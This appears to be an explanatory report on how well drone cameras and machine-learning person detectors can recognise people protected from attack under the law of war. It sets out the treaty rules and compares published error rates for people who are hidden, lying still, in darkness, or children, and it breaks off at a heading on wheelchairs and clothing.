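# How Reliably Can Machines Recognise People Protected from Attack in War?

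## Whom does the law of war protect from attack, and what would a sensor have to see?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It forbids them to attack civilians, medical staff, and soldiers who have surrendered or are helpless from wounds. For most of the law's history, a person with a weapon judged by eye whether someone belonged to one of these groups. Machines now do part of the looking. Armed drones have become central to many military operations, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* on the subject from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which monitors respect for this law. Machine-learning models can search a drone's pictures for people. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Anyone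 who relies on these machines needs to know how well they recognise a protected person, meaning anyone who may not lawfully be made the object of attack at that moment.

Suppose a small drone near a front line films a man lying face down in a field, not moving, with something long and dark beside him. He may be a farmer with a hoe who dropped to the ground when he heard the rotors. He may be an enemy rifleman waiting for the drone to pass, who is a lawful target even if he is asleep. The law protects the rifleman if a shell splinter has knocked him unconscious, but not if it only cut his arm and he can still fight. He may be lying down because he wants to surrender. He may be a medic from a civilian ambulance unit who carries a light weapon to defend patients and is still fully protected. Or he may be a civilian burying a mine under a farm track, who has lost his protection until he has gone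 home. The law protects four of these seven men and allows attacks on the other three, but all seven could look the same on camera.

### The treaty rules

Most of the written rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025; the United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel and India did not sign. The ICRC also regards the central targeting rules as customary law, which binds states outside the treaty.

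Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces of a party or to a population that rises spontaneously in arms against an invader. This is awkward for a sensor, because civilians are defined by the absence of a membership and not by any feature it could detect. Civilians are even harder to distinguish in civil wars. On the ICRC's reading, a member of a non-state armed group stops being a civilian only if his continuing job is to take part in the fighting, so someone who does purely political or administrative work for the same group remains a civilian.

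Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaty does not define that phrase. In 2009 the ICRC published its *Interpretive Guidance*, a set of recommendations under which an act must pass all three of the following tests to count as direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. And the act must be designed to help one side to the detriment of the other.

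Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) explain in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* that, under the second test, a civilian who plants a roadside bomb takes a direct part in hostilities. So does a lookout at an ambush, even if the ambush would have worked without him. A civilian who smuggles the bomb's components does not, even though the bomb could not be made without them. From the air, the planter and the smuggler both look like a man carrying a bag, and the lookout looks like a man standing at a corner.

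Participation also has a beginning and an end. The ICRC counts preparation for the specific act, the journey to it and the journey back. After that the civilian is protected again until the next act, which lawyers call the "revolving door". This rule caused some controversy among the experts the ICRC consulted, and the ICRC concedes in its guidance that it can make an effective military response harder. The argument for the rule is that nobody can reliably predict what a civilian will do next, even from repeated participation. Members of an armed group with a continuous combat function do not regain protection between acts; an enemy may attack them at any time until they leave that function. Two men asleep in neighbouring houses after the same ambush can therefore differ in status, because one has joined the group and the other helped it once.

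Soldiers and other fighters gain protection when they are hors de combat, or "out of the fight". Under Article 41, this applies to a person who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unconscious or so incapacitated by wounds or sickness that he cannot defend himself. In every case, he must also refrain from hostile acts and not try to escape. Michael Cottier explains in a legal commentary reproduced by the Case Matrix Network that a soldier who lays down his arms becomes a prisoner of war only when the enemy has him in its power, and that until then the ban on attacking him protects him. A soldier who surrenders to a drone with no enemy troops nearby is in this position.

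Article 41 protects a person whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat and also one whom the attacker should recognise as such "in the circumstances", so an honest failure to notice is not a complete defence. The text does not specify whether those circumstances include the limits of a cheap camera, or whether an attacker who chose the camera is responsible for what it could not show.

Medical personnel are protected because of their assignment. Additional Protocol I defines them as people whom a party to the conflict has assigned exclusively to medical purposes, permanently or for a limited period. The parties must try to make them identifiable, and civilian medical staff in a combat area should wear the distinctive emblem and carry an identity card. The emblem is only a sign of their protected status, and an enemy could fake it, which is a form of perfidy. Staff of a civilian medical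 unit may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients without the unit losing its protection. If others use the unit to harm the enemy, it loses protection only after a warning is ignored.

Article 57 obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is lawful, and to stop the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. Under Article 50, if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, they must be treated as one. To judge whether there is enough doubt for this rule to apply, the ICRC asks for the certainty that one can reasonably achieve in the situation, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to one's own forces or to protected people. It rejects the stricter standard of a criminal trial. No treaty expresses the required certainty as a percentage, so engineers cannot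 take a required accuracy directly from the law.

The United States long resisted the presumption. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, recounts that the original 2015 text of the Law of War Manual said that customary law contained no such presumption. A companion Lieber Institute post quotes a concern in earlier text of the manual that the presumption might tempt defenders to mix their fighters with civilians. In 2023 the U.S. Department of Defense reversed its position, and commanders must now presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

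Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian, but this presumption does not protect an enemy soldier in uniform, whose status is clear. The ICRC's guidance treats members of armed forces as lawful targets until they surrender or otherwise leave the fight. Once an attacker has recognised someone as a soldier, that person's protection therefore depends on the attacker noticing that he has surrendered or left the fight.

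The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 defines "protected persons" as people in the hands of a warring party or occupying power of which they are not nationals. *Are "Unprivileged Belligerents" Protected by the Civilians Convention and, If So, How?* (Zwanenburg, 2025) sets out further exclusions. The definition mostly concerns how people are treated under enemy authority. It does not cover a villager in her own country's unoccupied territory, but the law still forbids targeting her.

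### What a camera can and cannot show

The table sorts the elements of each rule by whether an image can show evidence of them. The legal conditions come from Additional Protocol I and the ICRC's guidance.

| Protected category | What a sensor might see | What depends on intent, past conduct or records | How quickly status can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian taking no part in hostilities | Clothing, absence of a weapon, everyday activity | Whether the person belongs to an armed force or group; the purpose of an ambiguous act | Within seconds, when preparation for a hostile act begins |
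| Civilian who took part earlier and has stopped | Movement away from the scene, then ordinary activity | Whether the return journey is over; whether the person has a lasting combat function | On completing the return; again with the next act |
| Surrendering fighter | Raised hands, a white flag, a discarded weapon | The intention behind the gesture | At once, in both directions: a hostile act or escape attempt ends protection |
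| Wounded, sick or unconscious fighter | Posture, stillness, blood, heat | Whether he is unable to defend himself or merely keeping still | In an instant when hit; ends with recovery of the ability to fight, or with a hostile act |
| Fighter in enemy hands | Guards, restraints, lack of a weapon | Who holds power over whom | At capture; ends with an escape attempt |
| Medical personnel | Emblem, stretcher, treatment of a casualty | Exclusive assignment to medical work | With the start or end of an assignment; for civilian units, after an unheeded warning |
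| Religious personnel | Emblem, sometimes dress | Exclusive ministry and attachment to a force or medical unit | With the start or end of the attachment |
| Person parachuting from an aircraft in distress | The parachute, perhaps the failing aircraft | Whether he is escaping or belongs to airborne troops, who have no such protection | On landing in enemy-held territory, where he must first get a chance to surrender unless he is plainly acting with hostility |

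Capture and descent by parachute come closest to being visible facts. For the other conditions, a machine has to work from stand-ins. In a 2019 policy note for the British organisation Article 36, Maya Brehm calls these "proxy indicators", meaning contours, features and gestures that represent a human being to the system. Brehm argues that even detecting a firearm would not be enough to make its holder a valid target, and that adding data on clothing, gestures, height and location would not solve the problem. A medic in the field or a farmer with a shotgun can be armed and still be protected from attack. The table shows only that several of the conditions cannot be seen in any single frame, not whether a model could learn the legal categories from examples.

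### From image to decision

A system that acts on people works in stages, and an error at one stage passes to the next.

Recognition depends first on what the sensor can resolve. If a camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a strip of ground 200 metres across, each pixel spans about ten centimetres. The man in the field is then some 17 pixels long and five wide, and his open hand covers one or two. If the camera does not resolve a hand signal, no later stage can recover it. The ICRC reports that human operators often find it difficult to tell lawful from unlawful targets with the low-resolution analogue cameras on cheap first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a forward-facing camera.

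Next, a person detector searches each image, draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame so that each person keeps one identity number. Legal protection can depend on what a person has just done, and the system's only record of that comes from the tracker. If a soldier throws away his rifle, walks behind a hedge and comes out with a new number, the system no longer connects him with the act that might have saved him. If a gunman and a bystander cross paths and the tracker swaps their numbers, the system attributes the gunman's earlier actions to the bystander.

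The classifier attaches a label such as "armed", "fighter" or "surrendering" to the tracked person. A decision rule then turns labels and scores into an attack, a request to a human, or an abstention, in which the system gives no classification and so no permission to attack. How much of this chain a human must perform is disputed. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, found no general answer in the law, which can be read as regulating only the effects of attacks or as also requiring human judgement along the way. They also note that because the surroundings partly trigger an autonomous weapon, its user decides further in advance, on assumptions about what will be true later, and may not know the exact target, place or time. A soldier can surrender after that decision and before the strike (see the last column of the table).

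Losses along the chain compound. If the detector finds 90 per cent of surrendering soldiers, the tracker follows 90 per cent of those, and the classifier reads the gesture correctly for 90 per cent of the remainder, the system recognises about 73 per cent of surrenders. Its maker could still truthfully advertise each component as 90 per cent reliable.

### Two kinds of error, and what each one costs

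Someone has to choose a confidence threshold, the score below which the system ignores the detector's marks. A test might include 100 people and 900 patches of ground that contain only bushes, rocks and livestock. The miss rate is the share of the people whom the detector fails to mark. The false alarm rate is the share of cases without the sought property that the detector wrongly reports as having it. In this test, that is the share of the 900 patches that it marks as people. The numbers below are invented, but real detectors follow the same pattern.

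| Confidence threshold | People marked, of 100 | Miss rate | Empty patches marked, of 900 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97 | 3% | 180 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10% | 45 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30% | 9 | 1% |

Raising the threshold can only remove marks. This reduces false alarms by removing some marks on bushes, but it increases misses by also removing marks on people who scored low because they were faint, distant or half hidden. Lowering the threshold brings both kinds of mark back. As long as some bushes score higher than some people, no threshold eliminates both errors, and only a better sensor or a better model can separate the scores. The scores rank marks against each other, but a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that the mark is right four times in five. A tester has to measure how often marks with that score are right.

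The same terms apply to the classifier, which may be used to identify "fighter" or "surrendering" instead of "person". In those cases, the two errors affect different people.

A system that looks for fighters raises a false alarm when it mistakes a civilian for one, which could lead to a deliberate strike on somebody whom the law protects. Article 50 puts the burden on the attacker here, which is a reason to set a high threshold for labelling somebody a fighter. With a high threshold, the system will miss some real fighters, who may kill somebody later. The ICRC's guidance allows attackers to weigh that danger, but a person whose status is in doubt must still be presumed a civilian.

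A system can fail to protect a surrendering soldier even if its detector found him and its classifier correctly labelled him an enemy soldier. A recognised enemy soldier may be attacked unless an exception applies, so if the system misses his surrender, nothing else protects him. A cautious designer would therefore set the threshold for "surrendering" low and accept that the system will sometimes spare armed soldiers who merely happened to lift their arms. An enemy who learns of the low threshold can exploit it. Caution calls for a low threshold here but a high one for labelling someone a soldier in the first place. A single figure for "accuracy" does not show where either threshold was set, which is the choice that matters most to the people in view.

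Nobody will target a bystander whom the detector never marks, but she can still be harmed by an attack on someone else. Article 57 forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and an estimate of that harm will leave her out. If she is lying in the next furrow when the drone strikes the man in the field, the system will have recorded only one person there, with high confidence. The ICRC raises this problem with poor drone images, which may not let an attacker judge whether an attack will harm civilians. Withholding fire when the classifier's confidence is low does not protect her either, because the classifier assesses only people the detector has marked.

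## How often do detectors miss people who are distant, hidden or lying down?

A person detector only has to find people, while the law also requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants. Even so, detectors can miss anywhere from a few per cent of people to nearly all of them, depending on distance, cover, posture and light.

### How a detector marks a person

Many drones use a family of detectors called YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). The program shrinks the image to a fixed size, often 640 pixels across, and passes it through layers of small filters learned in training. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations, such as a head above shoulders or two legs below a trunk. The network repeatedly merges neighbouring pixels until, in standard versions, each cell of the finest output grid covers 8 by 8 pixels. It gives a box and a confidence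 score for each cell. When several boxes overlap on what seems to be one person, the program keeps the one with the highest score. Testers commonly count a box as correct if its overlap with a hand-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

This merging does the most harm to small figures. At 17 by 5 pixels, the man in the field covers two or three cells, each of which mixes him with grass. In *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025) list this loss among the difficulties of finding people from drones, along with the top-down view, which changes a person's shape. From directly above, a standing man looks like an oval with a head in the middle. Lying down turns a man's usual outline on its side, and a network trained mostly on upright people may give that outline a low score. If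 a wall hides a man's legs, the later filters lose one of the combinations they respond to.

### Hidden legs on city streets

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) measured how much posture and occlusion affect pedestrian detection. They used 34,720 images from the EuroCity Persons Dense Pose collection, recorded by vehicle cameras in 31 European cities. For each of 194,909 pedestrians, the collection gives the positions of 17 points on the body, such as knees, wrists and eyes, and marks which of them are hidden. The team tested eight detectors: five specialised pedestrian detectors, two general-purpose YOLOv12 models, and a version of the smaller YOLOv12 with extra training on street pedestrians. The table gives each detector's miss rate at four confidence thresholds.

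| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-X, general | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |
| YOLOv12-S, general | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |
| YOLOv12-S, extra training | 3.4% | 22.9% | 33.6% | 56.8% |
| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |
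| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |

The first column makes every model look better than it is, because a threshold of 0 also accepts every false alarm. At a threshold of 0.5, the best detector missed one pedestrian in twelve and the worst missed more than four in ten.

Hiding a pedestrian's legs raised the miss rate most. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5 per cent of pedestrians on average. When a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, the miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and only 4.7 for eyes, ears and nose. Khoshkdahan and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian behind a low, wide obstacle such as a car, with only the head and upper body showing. In war, the obstacle could be the edge of a trench or a field of standing wheat.

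These figures do not isolate the effect of hiding a single joint, because whatever hides a person's ankles often hides their knees as well. The small effect of a hidden head, 4.7 points, is also a poor guide to what happens when a helmet or a sandbag covers someone's head. A point on the body counts as hidden even if the person's own body hides it, so anyone walking away from the camera has hidden eyes and a hidden nose. Almost a third of the pedestrians had their backs to the camera, and the detectors found them more easily than those facing it.

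Posture had a smaller effect. The detectors missed people with straight legs close together, who were probably standing still, 6.8 points more often than people with open or bent legs. They missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. All these gaps hardly changed when the team kept only pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, so appearing larger in the image does not make up for being hidden or in an unusual posture.

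A battlefield would be harder in nearly every respect. The street cameras looked at people from roughly their own height, and nearly everyone was standing or walking. The study left out anyone 60 pixels tall or less. The pedestrian detectors had also trained on pictures of the same kind of street. (Their errors also differ by age and skin tone, a separate problem.)

### How many pixels a person fills

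The width of ground that one pixel covers is the camera's distance from it, multiplied by the pixel's width on the sensor and divided by the focal length of the lens. For *NOMAD*, Russell Bernal, Scheirer and Cleland-Huang (2023) filmed 100 actors walking, lying down and hiding, using a camera with an 8-millimetre lens that produced frames 5,472 pixels wide. Each pixel covered 0.3 millimetres for every metre of distance, or 3 centimetres at 100 metres.

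Suppose a drone is 100 metres up and each pixel covers 3 centimetres of the ground directly below. A man lying there who is 1.75 metres tall, half a metre across the shoulders and 30 centimetres from chest to back is 1.75 ÷ 0.03 = 58 pixels long and 0.5 ÷ 0.03 = 17 pixels wide. If he stands up, the camera sees only the top of his head and shoulders, an area of 17 by 10 pixels. If the drone then moves 100 metres to one side at the same height, it is 141 metres from him and each pixel covers 4.2 centimetres. The slanting view shortens the standing man to about 1.24 metres, or 29 pixels.

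Many systems work on video with fewer pixels across than the full photograph, and the detector may shrink each frame further. The table shows how large the man would be, in pixels, in each case if the picture still covered the same ground.

| Width of the image used | Lying, drone overhead | Standing, drone overhead | Standing, drone 100 m up and 100 m to one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,472 pixels (full photograph) | 58 × 17 | 17 × 10 | 29 × 12 |
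| 1,920 pixels (ordinary video) | 20 × 6 | 6 × 4 | 10 × 4 |
| 640 pixels (common detector input) | 7 × 2 | 2 × 1 | 3 × 1 |

None of these figures reaches the 60 pixels that everyone in the EuroCity study exceeded. COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in all. The man lying down covers 986 pixels in the full photograph and 120 in the video, where he takes up about the same area as a square 11 pixels wide. Drone benchmarks do contain objects this small. The objects in the aerial scenes that *TOGBench* (2026) takes from the AI-TOD-v2 collection have a median side of about 12 pixels. In VisDrone, a set of drone images from 14 Chinese cities, 68 per cent of objects cover less than 32 by 32 pixels, according to *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026).

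A flight test by Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, shows how small a person can appear in an image before a detector usually misses them. Their drone filmed a walking person from 117.5 metres in video 3,840 pixels wide. They counted how often the person was among the detector's 16 highest-scoring marks, a lenient test because the other 15 could all be wrong. YOLO11n, a small standard detector that they had trained on search-and-rescue pictures, succeeded in 92 per cent of samples when it processed the frame in 24 full-resolution tiles. The rate was 89 per cent with the frame shrunk to 1,280 pixels, but only 1.8 per cent at 640. If their lens had the same field of view as the NOMAD camera, the walker measured about 10 by 6 pixels in the tiles, 3 by 2 in the 1,280-pixel frame and 2 by 1 in the 640-pixel frame.

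Surprisingly, 3 by 2 pixels could be enough to detect a person, but the walker wore red on bright gravel. The worst case for the pilot of a moving drone is someone whose clothing doesn't stand out like this.

### People who lie still

Venkat and Anjali also filmed a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes lying in the open at 117 metres, sitting by a tree at 90 metres, and half under branches at 60 metres. The best YOLO11n setting included this person among its 16 marks in at most 7.5 per cent of samples, and never did in some clips. When the person wore a bright vest, the figure rose to as much as 100 per cent at 90 metres and 95 per cent at 60 metres, but was at most 33 per cent at 117 metres.

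From overhead, a man lying down fills more pixels than a man standing up, so a lack of pixels cannot fully explain the misses. The results with the vest suggest that contrast with the ground matters a great deal. But height, posture and cover changed together from clip to clip, and the test involved one site and very few people, so its exact percentages would not carry over to another field.

This weakness matters legally because a detector may find lawful targets, such as soldiers walking on patrol, and miss protected people lying near them. A wounded soldier may lie still in a uniform that matches the ground, and a civilian who has taken cover may lie still in dull clothes.

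Cover makes people even harder to detect. The NOMAD images are labelled on a ten-step scale for how much of each actor's body is visible. Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2024) trained a detector on these images for a follow-up paper, *Psych-Occlusion*, and tested it on actors it had not seen. They judged its performance too poor whenever less than half of the body was visible and the drone was more than 10 metres away.

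Search-and-rescue teams face the same problem and have measured it for longer. One of their standard tests is HERIDAL, a collection of aerial pictures from mountain searches. Venkat and Anjali trained YOLO11n on some HERIDAL locations and tested it on others. It found 45 per cent of people, with 0.87 false alarms per image. In *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), three larger detectors found 75 to 79 per cent of people in HERIDAL's official test pictures, where nearly everyone measures between 32 and 96 pixels. The two tests differ in models, scoring and false alarms, so the choice of locations explains only some of the gap.

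High scores on HERIDAL have not carried over to real searches. Venkat and Anjali report that Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy ran a detector that had found 84 per cent of people on HERIDAL, along with a second program that looks for anything unusual, on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad. Neither program produced a useful lead. The detector missed members of the search team and marked bushes, rocks and branches as people. In another case, a YOLOv12 model failed on pictures from a police search over forest, taken from about 300 metres at 4 centimetres per pixel. On the same pictures, fewer than 3.5 per cent of the marks made by programs that look for anything unusual were correct.

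### Darkness, smoke and camouflage

Most of these pictures were taken on clear days. Vinaykumar and Kamasani added artificial smoke, dust and darkness to pictures from HERIDAL and from SARD, a set of lower-altitude drone pictures in which actors play injured or lost people. They set each detector's threshold on the clear pictures and kept it the same for the altered ones, as a user in the field would have to. The table gives the range across their three detectors.

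| Condition | People found, HERIDAL | People found, SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Smoke that lets through about a quarter of the light | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust that lets through about a quarter of the light | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Light reduced to a third | 0–45% | 18–42% |
| Light reduced to 13% | 0–11% | 1–8% |
| Light reduced to 4.5% | 0% | 0% |

The last row corresponds to a dim dusk, not a dark night. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because the detectors produced almost no correct marks at any score. On 300 real night pictures from VisDrone, a YOLOv11 model trained on SARD found 2 of 759 people. Those pictures show cities rather than countryside, which must explain some of the failure. Extra training on artificially darkened pictures raised the share of people found in the last row to between 6 and 19 per cent on SARD, but the model still found only 4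 people in the real night pictures.

When these detectors failed, they mostly left people unmarked, and the marks they did make were usually on a person. An operator therefore can't tell from an unmarked screen whether a field is deserted or the detector has stopped working. As a simple precaution, Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest that the drone measure the light around it, so that its users can stop relying on the detector when there is too little.

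Thermal cameras record body heat, so they work without daylight, but a person must still cover enough pixels and be warmer or colder than the background to be detected. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) describes HIT-UAV as a set of thermal drone pictures taken from 60 to 130 metres up. Venkat and Anjali's YOLO11n detector found 54.5 per cent of the people in these pictures, with 0.14 false alarms per frame. They used separate recordings for training and testing, unlike the dataset's published split. When they applied this stricter split to a much smaller detector of their own, the share of people it found fell from 32.7 to 12.3 per cent, so other published scores on this benchmark may be too high.

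Ordinary military camouflage is harder to put a number on, because tests of it tend to use equipment. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) includes 303 pictures of military vehicles under branches, nets or special camouflage materials, but most are close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle is plainly visible. They test whether a model can name the type of vehicle, and tell us little about finding a soldier in a hedge. The earth-coloured clothes in Venkat and Anjali's flights are a closer comparison, although ordinary clothes are not designed to hide anyone. (Patterns designed to defeat a detector are a different matter again.)

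Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, is more confident in computer vision. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) argues that the technology is mature and that institutions are holding it back. It discusses vehicles, vessels and missile launchers, and warns that training labels must keep up with new camouflage. Computer vision could be mature for those targets and still miss people. From overhead, a truck 7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers twenty times as many pixels as a man lying beside it, so success with trucks is no evidence that a system would find him.

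### What more views, more time and more sensors add

The best results for hidden people come from combining many pictures. In airborne optical sectioning, a drone photographs the same ground from many positions along its path. A computer shifts the pictures so that every point on the ground lines up, and then averages them. Suppose leaves hide a man in 21 of 30 pictures. The other nine all show his warm body in the same place, while the leaves, which are nearer to the camera, appear in a different place in each picture, so averaging blurs them.

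David Schedl, Indrajit Kurmi and Oliver Bimber flew such a system with a thermal camera and published the results in 2021. According to Venkat and Anjali, 42 people hid from the drone over the course of 17 field trials, and the system detected 38 of them. On flights along planned paths, it raised a single false alarm. But the drone flew at a height of about 35 metres and a speed of one metre per second, and the people kept still and were warmer than the forest floor. The drone covered about six hectares in eight flights. The method suits a wounded man under trees better than someone running between them, and an enemy may soon bring down a drone that flies so low and slowly.

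In *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion*, Jain and Kothari (2026) tested whether a laser scanner could detect a white board behind about 30 centimetres of vegetation. They could not reliably pick out the board after about nine minutes of scanning, even though it reflects light well and should have been easy to detect. They tested only one type of scanner.

Watching for longer may not make a detector much more likely to find a man who is lying still, because successive frames are not independent. If he stays in the same grass under the same light, the detector will probably give him the same low score each time. If the frames were independent, a detector with a 10 per cent chance of finding him in each one would have a 96 per cent chance of finding him at least once in 30 frames. When Venkat and Anjali gave their own small thermal detector a short memory across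 frames, false alarms fell from 0.20 to 0.11 per frame, but they could not establish that it found more people. Russell Bernal and colleagues hope for more from a moving drone, which may pass a gap in the cover and see more of the body.

Rechecking a detector's results with a second model helped somewhat. Venkat and Anjali sent YOLO11n's 16 best image crops to a computer on the ground, where another network scored them again. On HERIDAL, this raised the share of people found from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent. The second network cannot find anyone outside those 16 crops, and the method needs a radio link, which an enemy may jam.

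Thermal and visible cameras fail for different reasons, so combining them should help. Jain and Kothari found that merging the two pictures made people easier to see in shadow and behind thin vegetation, but they judged this by eye and did not count how many more people a detector found. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) gives figures for a system that detects drones in the air. Combining the cameras increased the share of drones found by 6.7 per cent over the visible camera alone, but by only 0.7 per cent over the thermal camera alone. In that test, nearly all of the benefit came from the thermal camera.

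A drone can also fly lower for a better look, which Russell Bernal and colleagues propose when a detection is uncertain. The detector may then need different settings. In Venkat and Anjali's flights, the tiled version of YOLO11n that did best at 117.5 metres marked the walker in only 3.8 per cent of samples at 9.3 metres, where the person appeared far larger than those in its training pictures. A version trained on everyday photographs marked the walker in 88.5 per cent of samples at 9.3 metres, but in no more than 16 per cent at 117.5 metres.

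## Do detectors work equally well for all people and places?

A detector may miss children more often than adults, or do worse in a country that looks different from its training pictures, even when everyone is in plain view.

Such inequality can do harm at two stages. If a detector misses a child, the attacker's estimate of civilian harm will not include her. If it marks a farmer and a classifier then wrongly labels him a fighter, the attacker may strike him on purpose. Detecting more people does not correct the classifier's errors and can lead to more of them. Suppose a classifier mistakes one in ten civilians for fighters. If the detector marks 560 of 1,000 civilians, the classifier will mislabel 56 of them. If a better detector marks 760, the number mislabelled will rise to 76.

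### Children and adults

To measure unequal detection, a tester works out the miss rate for each group and subtracts one from the other:

gap = miss rate for children − miss rate for adults

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight detectors on four sets of street pictures. They labelled 20,115 pedestrians as children or adults, using only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. In the revised version of the study, the detectors missed on average 43.89 per cent of children and 23.75 per cent of adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. They missed children 1.85 times as often as adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

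The table gives the revised results for each detector. The adult figures come from a random 80 per cent of the adults.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points (before rounding) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.5 | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.9 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.7% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.3 |
| RetinaNet | 14.3% | 44.3% | 30.1 | 3.1 |
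| MGAN | 33.2% | 46.5% | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.4% | 53.5% | 17.1 | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.5% | 50.4% | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.3% | 16.9 | 1.4 |

The detectors that did best with adults had the highest ratios of child to adult miss rates. Cascade R-CNN missed one adult in twenty but more than one child in four. Only 591 of the labelled pedestrians were children, so its miss rate for everyone combined would be about 5.7 per cent, which would hide how often it missed children.

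An earlier paper, Brandão's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), compared 33 older methods on 589 pedestrians, of whom 7 per cent, or about 41, were children. All of the 24 best methods missed children more often than adults. The paper gives the average gap as "0.07 percentage points" for those 24 and 0.04 for all 33, but these numbers are fractions, so the gaps are 7 and 4 percentage points. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few children and one person labelled them all, but its direction matches that found in the later, much larger study.

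Size is the most likely reason that detectors miss children more often than adults. Children fill fewer pixels, and Li and colleagues found that the pedestrians detectors missed tended to have smaller bounding boxes. But Brandão points out that children also run, bend down and sit more than adults, and appear less often in training images. The two studies cannot separate these causes.

If detectors miss children more often mainly because children are smaller, the problem should be worse from a drone. In ordinary video from 100 metres up, a man lying on the ground measures about 20 by 6 pixels. A child 1.1 metres tall would measure about 13 by 4, less than half the area.

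The detectors found men and women about equally well in daytime street pictures. At night, they missed 40.1 per cent of women and 36.6 per cent of men in the 2023 version of Li and colleagues' study. In the revised version, they also missed women more often after dark.

### Skin tone

The evidence on skin tone is much less consistent. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) divided pedestrians in BDD100K, a large set of driving pictures, into the lighter and darker halves of the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. Detectors were worse at finding pedestrians in the darker half, and neither the time of day nor whether pedestrians were partly hidden explained the difference.

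The first version of Li and colleagues' study seemed to confirm this. On average, the eight detectors missed 38.6 per cent of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.1 per cent of light-skinned ones, and the gap grew from 7.1 points by day to 9.7 at night. But nearly all of the average gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 31 and 28 points. Those gaps are gone from the revised version. In dry weather, for example, YOLOX now misses 3.5 per cent of dark-skinned pedestrians and 4.2 per cent of light-skinned ones. Li and colleagues no longer find a significant average gap, so their evidence no longer fully supports the original title. They still find larger differences between groups at night than by day.

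People in real photographs differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one difference. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, therefore supplemented photographs with a driving simulator, where they could change the fog, the light or a figure's skin tone separately. Skin tone affected their detector's results, but how it did so depended on which people were in the sample.

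Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) examined one such conflict in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. They built FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Person detectors did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE but better on people with lighter skin in FACET, an older test collection. For one detector, Faster R-CNN, the difference was no longer significant when the team kept only pictures in which most of the body was visible, so a skin-tone gap in a test can come from differences in how much of people's bodies the pictures show.

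Skin tone probably affects detection less from a high drone than at street level. In ordinary video from 100 metres, a face 15 centimetres wide spans two pixels or fewer, and most of the image is clothing and ground.

### Wheelchairs, crutches and clothing

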